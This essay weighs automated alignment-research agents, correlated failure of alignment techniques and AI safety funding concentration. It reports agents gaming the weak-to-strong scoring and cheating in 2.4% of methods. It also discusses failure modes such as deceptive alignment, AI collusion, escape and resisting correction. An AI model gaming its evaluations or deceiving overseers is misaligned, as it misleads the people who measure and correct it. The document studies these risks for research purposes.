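Automated alignment researchers can share everything they find without giving up a prize, and a funder can start as many as the budget allows. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine such agents. Each was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working in its own isolated computing environment. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results, and posted their findings and code for the others to use.

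They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their human supervisors. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. A stronger model then learns from those labels. If it simply copies them, it copies the mistakes. Researchers want a training method that lets the stronger model use its existing knowledge to outperform the weak one.

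They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. Together they used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

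That comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The people were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their gain may have come from fitting their methods to that test. Some agents gamed the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Results on other data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

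The researchers then used Anthropic's production training system to try one of the agents' methods, which had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspected that their way of eliciting the large model's own judgements was too crude, and they tested only one method. Still, running more agents on a small model will keep raising the best score on that model, whether or not the winning method works on production models.

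### Assigning different directions

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for reading a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine, with no assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower PGR. Anthropic put that PGR at almost three times the human result, or somewhat under 0.7.

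To measure the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families, including self-training, data filtering and combining several models. At each stage they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of active agents working in family i. Entropy is zero when all the agents are in one family, and 3.17 bits when nine agents are in nine different ones. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of families. If six agents try self-training and the other three each try something different, H is 1.45 bits, equivalent to fewer than three families in equal use.

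The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, while assigned directions kept the other team spread out. Copies of one model are trained on the same data, so it isn't surprising that they propose similar ideas.

More detailed instructions worked badly. In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write many specific ideas for the agents to carry out. These ideas were heavily weighted towards self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents given only a vague direction could run a small test first and change course if the result was poor.

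This evidence comes from one team with directions and one without. The published confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling the agents within each team, so they don't measure how much two teams with the same instructions would differ. It is easy to believe that the directions increased variety, but less certain how much of the difference in final score came from that variety.

Several very different methods beat the human result by a wide margin. One found a signal inside the strong model that seemed to separate true answers from false ones, and relied mainly on examples where that signal agreed with the teacher (0.93). Another kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's way of organising information (0.75). A third trained first on the examples the teacher was most confident about (0.68). Some successes came from directions the researchers had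 expected to fail.

Wen and colleagues concluded that variety might make up for a lack of research taste, the ability to sense in advance which ideas are promising. That is plausible when a trial takes a few hours and returns a score. But many approaches to this problem worked to some extent, so it is a poor model of a field where perhaps one line of research in a hundred would succeed.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

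A larger study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, found much less benefit from variety. It gave agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, devising training methods for small open models. Each method used about 30 minutes of training on a single processor.

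The score combined three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method closed, as a fraction. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that did not improve on at least one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

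The agents proposed 1,601 methods. The best method for each failure closed part of the gap, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Each of these methods also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers found cheating in 2.4% of all the methods, but in none of those they reported as the best.

Experienced people did worse than the agents, although the comparison was again uneven. Twenty-eight alignment researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result on each failure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, picking the highest of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the result is.

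The agents mostly settled on one technique per failure. In 98% of the sycophancy methods, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that dominates the published work. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. These categories are broad, and the methods within them differed in important ways. For instance, 74% of methods in the main sycophancy run also altered the model's internal activity directly.

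Averaged over the ten runs, scores kept climbing while the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or declined slightly. The runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the time, which Chen and colleagues described as the productive, exploratory phase. But variety was only slightly higher then than later, and most searches make their easiest gains first, so the timing does not show that exploration caused the improvement.

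They also tested whether human guidance helped. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, they then compared seven teams in which the agents had no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The teams without human ideas finished highest on average, though all the differences were within the margin of error.

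Teams whose agents were given different human ideas searched more widely at first. They started at 1.9 bits of entropy (about 3.7 effective families), while teams that shared an idea started at 1.5 bits (about 2.8). This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families out of a possible eight.

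A stronger push for variety had mixed results. In two further runs, agents could train a method only if an AI judge rated it sufficiently novel. The best score for sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the best score for power seeking stayed at 41%. The researchers had another AI system probe the winning models in open-ended conversations. The winners of the novelty runs were much safer than the winners of the ordinary runs on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

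Another set of runs shows that extra attempts can achieve little when agents are limited to one family of methods. When agents working on sycophancy could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they tried more methods than in any other run. Letting them also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, but the differences are large. The result resembles the wartime work on penicillin, where adding teams of chemists could not make up for a missing method.

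### Sharing results

The agents in both studies could read one another's findings. To test whether this helped, Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy run and compared the best scores after 150 methods. The five agents closed 17.1% of the gap without the forum and 23.3% with it. These were single runs, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these two did, so the result is only suggestive.

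If the effect is real, the agents stack in Soares's sense, though he thought leading human researchers do not. Agents that work on the same measurable goal and can run one another's code can combine their efforts much more easily than theorists who disagree about basic concepts. Sharing may also make the agents converge on similar methods, because they all see the same ranking of methods and can copy the top ones.

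### Why the two studies might disagree

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, using Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Train a strong model with a weak teacher | Reduce a known failure in a small model |
| Starting material | Background knowledge and code for known methods | A shared survey of published methods, and web search |
| Score | PGR on one task | Geometric mean of three to five tests |
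| Directions | A vague one for each agent | A detailed human proposal |
| Teams in the comparison | One with directions, one without | Seven of each type, for one failure |
| Effect of different directions | Faster progress and a higher final score | No detectable gain |

Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is an interpretation. The kind of direction the agents received is probably the most useful clue. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a complete proposal and told it to implement the proposal faithfully before trying anything else. Detailed ideas had also worked badly in the earlier weak-to-strong trials. The August result may therefore show only that full proposals are a poor way to get agents to explore different approaches, not that vague directions would fail.

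The survey of published methods may matter too. Before the August runs began, four other agents read the literature and described the methods they found. Every team could use their survey, so even a team with no assigned directions started with many methods to choose from. A survey also shows which technique the field prefers, and that may be why so many agents chose the same one. The agents in the weak-to-strong study had less to read and may have needed the prompts to think of anything beyond self-training.

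Convergence is also sensible when one technique is the best available. In the runs on jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, agents switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it was scoring better, so they were not stuck on the earlier technique. As in Zollman's simulations, variety has to last only until the group finds the better option. The 30-minute training limit narrowed the choice further by discouraging slow techniques. Only two of the 1,601 methods relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

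The scoring may also have contributed, because a geometric mean favours methods that improve every test a little over specialised ones that do very well on a single test. The difference in models may have contributed too, since Opus 4.8 is newer and may need less help to explore. Chance could explain some of the April result, since it compares only two teams.

More runs support the finding that detailed human proposals don't help, but those runs used problems that already had published solutions and good tests. Research on alignment problems that have neither may need more deliberate variety. Vague directions take almost no effort to write, so a funder using automated researchers can reasonably assign them anyway.

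However, a funder should not count each agent as a separate line of research. At $18,000 for a team of nine, $1 million would pay for about 55 teams, or nearly 500 agents. If they all drifted towards self-training, the funder would have paid for a thorough search of only one family of methods. Using models from several companies might help, but neither study tested that.

### Serial time

Wen and colleagues suggested that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. This is possible only for work that can be done in parallel. Training a model in their experiment took up to two hours. If an agent needs the result of one two-hour run before it can design the next, it can complete about three runs in six hours, however many other agents are working.

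The August study was fast largely because its experiments took only half an hour each. The average agent proposed about 32 methods, one after another. If each had needed a week-long experiment, the same sequence would have taken more than seven months. More agents could run some of those experiments at the same time, but would have to choose them without knowing the results of the earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Yudkowsky had a similar fear in 2013, that extra resources would speed up competing work more than alignment work. Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which experiments will succeed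 and looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Good short tests, if they exist, would shorten each step, while better predictions would mainly reduce the number of steps.

Shortening the steps in a line of research raises the chance of success far more than adding lines. If a line takes 30 years, ten of them spent waiting for experiments, and agents do everything else ten times as fast, the line takes 12 years. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring it below ten. If the 12 years consist of six sequential steps, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a mean of two years, the chance of finishing within a decade is 38%, compared with 1.7% when the mean is five years. Five of the faster lines give a 90% chance of at least one success within the decade, which would otherwise take 138 of the slower ones.

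Parallel agents can shorten a sequence of steps if attempts often fail and somebody can tell when one has succeeded. For example, if an agent completes each of ten steps on 35% of its attempts, one agent that retries each step until it succeeds needs about 29 attempts in total. If ten agents attempt every step together and their failures are independent, the sequence takes about ten rounds. Adding more agents cannot reduce this below ten, because the steps must be done in order. Copies of the same model will often fail at the same step, so the real saving is probably smaller.

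The 35% figure comes from *Research acceleration*, a study OpenAI published in November 2026 on how coding agents affect its work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The tasks come from AI research in general, so the results do not show that alignment is speeding up relative to everything else.

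People also still do some of the steps in the sequence. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company had not shown that more agent time produced proportionally more science. Its researchers also gained much more computing power over the same period, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate.

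In at least one case, agents did a substantial piece of alignment work in days. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap on an audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. Unlike the method that failed to transfer to Sonnet 4, this solution came from a search on the large model itself. The audit covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

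Longer searches brought diminishing returns. In two other experiments, 12 agents spent a week improving larger open models on ten kinds of failure at once. On one model, the best score was 17% after the first day and 22% at the end of the week. On the other, it rose from 20% after a day to 39% by the third day, then did not improve over the next 80 hours and 112 submissions. The agents did find methods with higher safety scores, but nearly all of them made the model refuse more harmless requests, and the researchers rejected them.

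Neither study tested agents on the slow conceptual work that Soares had in mind, which has no score for them to improve. Agents might still help indirectly by taking on well-specified problems, which Wen and colleagues argued would free people for vaguer and riskier bets that need human judgement. Soares thought good support might double a leading researcher's speed, but even if agents did that, a 30-year line of research would still take 15 years.

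## Whether alignment approaches would fail together

A team of AI agents that all settle on self-training will all fail if self-training doesn't work. Human researchers' approaches can share a weakness in the same way, even if the researchers have never met. Someone funding many bets can calculate how much this matters.

### Fifty lines and one shared assumption

If 50 lines of research each have a 5% chance of producing a solution before the deadline, and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

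Now suppose that all 50 rest on one assumption, for instance that people can reliably judge an AI's work. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each line has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others. If it is false, none of them can succeed. Each line still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.9^50) = 0.5 × 0.995 = 50%.

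If the lines divide into two families of 25, each with its own assumption, then each family has a 46.4% chance of producing a success (0.5 × (1 − 0.9^25)). The chance that at least one family does is 71% (1 − 0.536^2). With five families of ten, each has a 32.6% chance (0.5 × (1 − 0.9^10)), and the overall chance is 86% (1 − 0.674^5).

| Arrangement of the 50 lines | Chance that a given family succeeds | Chance of at least one success |
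|---|---|---|
| 1 family of 50 | 49.7% | 50% |
| 2 families of 25 | 46.4% | 71% |
| 5 families of 10 | 32.6% | 86% |
| 10 families of 5 | 20.5% | 90% |
| 50 independent lines | 5% | 92% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few families. If a funder already has 50 lines in one family, adding more there, however many, will raise the chance of success by less than 0.3 percentage points, because that chance can never exceed 50%. A single line in a new family adds 2.5 points. Even if that line had only a 0.1% chance of success, it would add about twice as much as a 51st line in the old family.

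The difference is much smaller when the old family has few lines. If it has one, a second adds 4.5 points, and a line in a new family adds 4.75. If it has ten, a line in a new family adds about twice as much as another in the old one.

A funder who compared the 50 lines in the family two at a time could easily overlook this kind of dependence. The correlation between any two is only about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The dependence still cuts the chance of success nearly in half, because all 50 lines share the same assumption.

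Finding out early whether an assumption is true helps most when there are several families to choose from. If a funder can test the assumptions of two families and then put all 50 lines into one that passes, the chance of success rises from 71% to 75%. With five families, it rises from 86% to 96%.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To see how far real techniques share their weaknesses, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven of them:

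- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)* replaces some or all of those people with an AI that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*, the subject of the experiment with nine agents, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- *Debate* rewards AI systems for winning arguments before a human judge.
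- *Iterated amplification* trains AI systems on the results a person reaches by splitting up hard tasks with their help, then repeats the process.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
- *Scientist AI*, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others, is a system that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

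For each technique, Dung and Mai judged whether seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not pay the extra cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
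| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models carry over what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

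RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of these weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are also vulnerable to collusion, which does not affect RLHF because people give the feedback. According to the table, any condition that would defeat RLHF would therefore defeat the other two as well. By contrast, Scientist AI's clearest weakness is that it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies might not use it even if it were safe.

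As a rough calculation, suppose each of the seven conditions has a 20% chance of arising, independently of the others, and always defeats the techniques it threatens. RLHF then has a 33% chance of working. If a funder adds RLAIF and weak-to-strong training, the chance that at least one technique works is still 33%, but adding Scientist AI instead raises it to 63%, even if both conditions marked unclear would defeat Scientist AI.

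The scores in the table are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements. For example, the only reason they give for RLAIF's vulnerability to narrow bad training is that it resembles RLHF, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the models in the original experiments had learned from AI feedback. They did not estimate how likely each condition is or how often it would cause a failure. They call the analysis highly exploratory and expect experiments to change it.

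Dung and Mai's table is also inconsistent in places with their explanations. They mark amplification as safe from early deception and from collusion, but they write that AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Later they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception. If the explanations are right, amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, and early deception threatens five of the seven techniques. They also mark sudden or extreme capability as unclear for Scientist AI, but their explanation describes it as a failure mode. A capable enough system might develop goals anyway, or a person might misuse it. With these corrections, the unusual proposals look less safe, although Scientist AI still shares few failure modes with RLHF.

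Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because each is strong where the other is weak. Dangerous generalisation from alignment training is the only condition in the table that threatens both. They also see a case for public funding of Scientist AI and amplification, since private companies are unlikely to accept the cost. A philanthropist could pay for the research, but persuading companies to use a less capable system is mostly a political problem.

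### Layers in one system and rival lines

Dung and Mai focus mainly on defence in depth, which means protecting a system with several safeguards so that it stays safe if some fail. OpenAI lists this among its safety principles, and Google DeepMind has adopted it against misuse. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

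Even a rare shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having many safeguards. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, the chance of total failure is slightly over 1%, about a hundred million times higher than if the safeguards failed independently.

Someone who funds rival lines of research also wants failures to be independent, but considers the portfolio a success if any one line produces an adequate solution, even if nobody combines it with the others. A method that blocks 90% of dangerous actions would probably count as a failure by this standard, yet it could be a very useful layer.

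Layered safeguards, on the other hand, have to stop every dangerous action. Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss one in 1,000. If an AI system attempts 1,000 such actions, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets past all three.

Techniques used as layers must also be compatible. Companies can easily add RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering to a pretrained language model. Debate and amplification are designed for models that acquire abilities and alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI would need new training methods and a new design. So the four techniques that are easiest to combine include the three whose weaknesses overlap most. Research lines funded as alternatives don't have to be compatible, so a funder can back Scientist AI even if nobody ever manages to add it to an ordinary language model.

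A method can also be useful as a backup. Dung and Mai mention research on training agents that do not resist being shut down. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem in ordinary models, developers could switch to training agents this way. A backup has to work under the conditions in which the main method fails, but the two don't have to work in the same system.

A funder who wants better safety layers may reasonably fund work to make existing techniques more reliable. But Dung and Mai argue that even then, research should often favour a technique with different weaknesses over one that fails less often but at the same times as the others. The case for new families of techniques is even stronger when the funder wants to find one line of research that works, because the old family may have no chance of working.

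### What the field works on

For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the research group Arb Research went through a year of alignment papers, forum posts and social media up to November 2025. The review sorts the work into more than 70 agendas and gives the number of outputs it lists for each. Leaving out its separate entries for AI companies, the totals are these:

| Type of work | Agendas | Listed outputs |
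|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour from the outside | 25 | 222 |
| Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings | 14 | 202 |
| Tests of what models can and will do | 12 | 183 |
| Theory, including agent foundations | 9 | 65 |
| Alignment among many people or many AI systems | 6 | 62 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 3 | 13 |

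The first three types make up 79% of the outputs and mostly concern current neural networks, especially language models. Theory makes up 8%, and safe-by-design systems make up less than 2%, with two outputs on Scientist AI.

These are counts of publications, not of people or money, and some publications appear under more than one agenda. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each agenda and admits that it mostly captures work that is ready to write up, so the counts probably under-represent slow conceptual research of the kind Soares describes. A commenter from the consultancy AE Studio pointed out that a language model appeared to have invented the titles listed for its work, so the details need checking.

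Staffing also seems heavily concentrated. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work full-time on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour during or after its main training and includes RLHF. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives a total of about 600 people for the whole technical field. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of researchers doing iterative alignment, because the two estimates almost certainly count different people, and one reader thought the total left out dozens of organisations.

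Separate agendas can share many assumptions. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) covers prompting a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more generally. The same review's *Inference-time* (2025) covers changing a model's internal activity while it runs. Both web pages list the same assumptions, word for word. They assume that language models might scale up to general AI, that progress is mostly smooth, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and easier to achieve than the relevant capabilities. The identical wording suggests that the reviewers wrote one description for a group of agendas, so individual researchers may not accept all of it. But if language models turn out to be good at deception from the start, both methods could fail.

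The reviewers also guessed which problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) uses a list of 13 by the researcher known as davidad:

| Problem | Agendas that address it |
|---|---|
| Goals carry over badly to new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligent AI can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
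| Superintelligent AI can hack software that supervises it | 13 |
| AI systems with many different goals will all seek power and survival | 8 |
| An AI in a secure environment might escape | 8 |
| AI systems have reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Somebody else may deploy unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Plans that would prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand | 0 |

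The remaining four problems have one to four agendas each. The most popular problem, goals that carry over badly, is closely related to the weakness that Dung and Mai found in six of their seven techniques, so researchers are not neglecting the most widely shared danger. The figure for unsafe deployment by others is low partly because the review leaves out policy. Still, 29 agendas on a problem are not independent attempts if most of them study the same kind of model.

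### Where the money comes from

Most philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants came to about $400 million in 2025, or 72% of the total for the funders the bulletin covers. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving's share would then fall to about 56%. These are rough estimates that include policy work and count some money twice.

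Technical research received a smaller part of this money. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the organisation made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, totalling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. He described its approach to AI as "spreading our bets" and said it had no single theory of how to make AI go well.

Berger also wrote that his staff thought technical safety was now held back mainly by a lack of money and talent, rather than by the earlier lack of useful research paradigms. Better models had made experiments more practical, and a call for proposals in several priority directions brought in much of the extra work. Soares, by contrast, believes alignment still lacks the right concepts. If he is right, much of the new money has probably expanded existing families of approaches.

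In 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety and exceeds everything it gave to technical safety in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, and a small part will go to alignment research elsewhere. Resolution hopes to achieve alignment with higher confidence or to find evidence of why it is hard. The grant could therefore support several lines of research, but it gives one organisation a great deal of influence over which ones.

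Small bets can also be absorbed into a larger one. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people who give out money on Manifund's behalf provided $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus in August 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution. Manifund reasonably presents this as a success, though it chose the example while raising money. The merger also left the field with one fewer independent organisation.

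The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has funded a more varied set of projects. In its call for proposals, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas the safety community "currently underrates", though many of its alignment questions were about debate and related ways of supervising AI, which its own team studied. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 from a £27 million fund, an average of about £450,000 each.

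The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. One project develops Scientist AI. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris use the theory of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict. Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects: a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a study of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences.

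These projects draw on different fields, but they may still share assumptions. A better training algorithm and better data on preferences both help only if developers keep training their systems roughly as they do now. The programme may also run for only one round. When it announced the awards, UK AISI planned to take new applications in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

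Other funders have favoured particular approaches. Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million in 2026 for interpretability projects on deceptive behaviour in large language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency bet heavily on Safeguarded AI, a programme outside the mainstream that seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the programme's budget at £59 million, more than twice what the 60 alignment awards received.

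Lines of research with the same funder can lose their money at the same time even if they share no scientific assumptions. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next increase in safety funding depended on AI companies listing on the stock market. Anthropic has since listed. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the value of the leading companies fell by 80%, and suspected that the largest individual donors also have much of their wealth in AI. AI companies also fund some research directly. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million for UK AISI's awards.

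A respondent to Chen suggested that losing safety funding in an AI crash might not matter, because the funding would be worth much less then. That is partly right, since a crash would probably delay the deadline. But the delay would also make slow research more likely to finish in time, and a sudden loss of funding could break up the groups doing it.

Shared judgement among funders is a subtler problem. If a few people with similar training choose most of the projects, they can repeat one mistake across hundreds of grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, most of the money depends on a tiny number of advisers, and a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The piece is a recruitment notice, so it may overstate the shortage of grantmakers.

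### Partial dependence and neglected approaches

The family model overstates the risk that lines of research will fail together, because it assumes that a false assumption makes every line that depends on it useless. Usually the dependence is weaker. Research on why models misbehave may still be useful even if nobody can supervise them reliably, and an interpretability tool built for language models may work on some of their successors.

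Suppose each of the 50 lines has an 8% chance of success if the shared assumption is true and a 2% chance if it is false. The average is still 5%, and the chance of at least one success is

0.5 × (1 − 0.92^50) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^50) = 81%.

That is well below the 92% for independent lines, but much better than 50%. The funder can also keep raising it by adding lines, because a line may succeed even when the assumption is false. A funder therefore needs to ask which lines share an assumption and how much less likely each is to succeed if that assumption is false.

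Families also overlap in practice. Debate depends on human judgement, as RLHF does, but does not share RLHF's vulnerability to early deception. Representation engineering shares that vulnerability but not the dependence on human judgement. Counting the families is therefore not enough to tell whether they would fail together, because the answer depends on which assumption one is worried about.

AE Studio, a software consultancy, argues for pursuing neglected alignment approaches. It suspects that mainstream research has explored only a small part of a vast space of ideas, and may have settled on ones that are better than similar ideas but not the best available. Its simplified model uses the same calculation as the hundred small teams example. If 100 neglected approaches each have a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is.

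AE Studio says it treats each approach's chance of success as independent only for simplicity, but this simplification matters a great deal. Suppose all the approaches share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, and each independently has a 2% chance of success if it is true. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 43% with 100 approaches and 50% with 1,000.

Several of the ten ideas on AE Studio's own list would fail together if brain-computer interfaces did not improve quickly enough. Five of the ten rely on neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces: copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy and cooperation, enhancing human researchers, mapping people's values from brain activity, using brain signals to train AI, and combining neuroscience with interpretability. Four others would expand the field by finding talented people, starting safety businesses, lending engineers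 to researchers, and lobbying governments for money. The tenth is AI with provable safety guarantees.

The list would still add variety to a field that mostly studies language models. AE Studio's reason for thinking the brain research is neglected is also plausible, since alignment researchers usually come from mathematics and computer science and may not know much cognitive science. Other approaches may be neglected because people examined them and found them unpromising. But when a family already has dozens of lines of research, an approach from outside it can be worth trying even if its chance of success is much lower, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

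Funders have made some attempts to find such approaches. UK AISI wanted researchers from outside the field, and the Refine incubator tried to help people develop their own new approaches. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on AI safety problems that "no one owns", but work on those problems won't necessarily produce a new family of approaches. Ten new organisations that all test language models, for example, would fill gaps in the field but still rely on its main assumption.

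### When concentration is right

The strong focus on language models may be correct. Language models are the most capable general AI systems today, and companies are using them to develop their successors. If dangerous systems descend from current models, research on current models is the most likely to apply to them. A shared assumption does no harm if it is true. For example, all six leading American vaccine candidates depended on the coronavirus's spike protein, and most of them worked.

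Existing methods are also making some progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. But the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes, and problems such as resistance to deliberate attacks remain unsolved. The paper's graphs are made up to illustrate the author's intuitions. Progress on today's models is also weaker evidence about systems that are better at deceiving the people who test them.

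Whether to add another line of research to the favoured family depends on how many lines that family already has. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the dangerous systems will be language models and a 10% chance that they will be something else, and that each line works in only one of these cases. If each line has a 10% chance of success when its case occurs, the first 21 lines should all be for language models and the 22nd should be for the alternative. With 50 lines, devoting all of them to language models gives a 90% chance of at least one success, while devoting 35 to language models and 15 to the alternative gives 96%.

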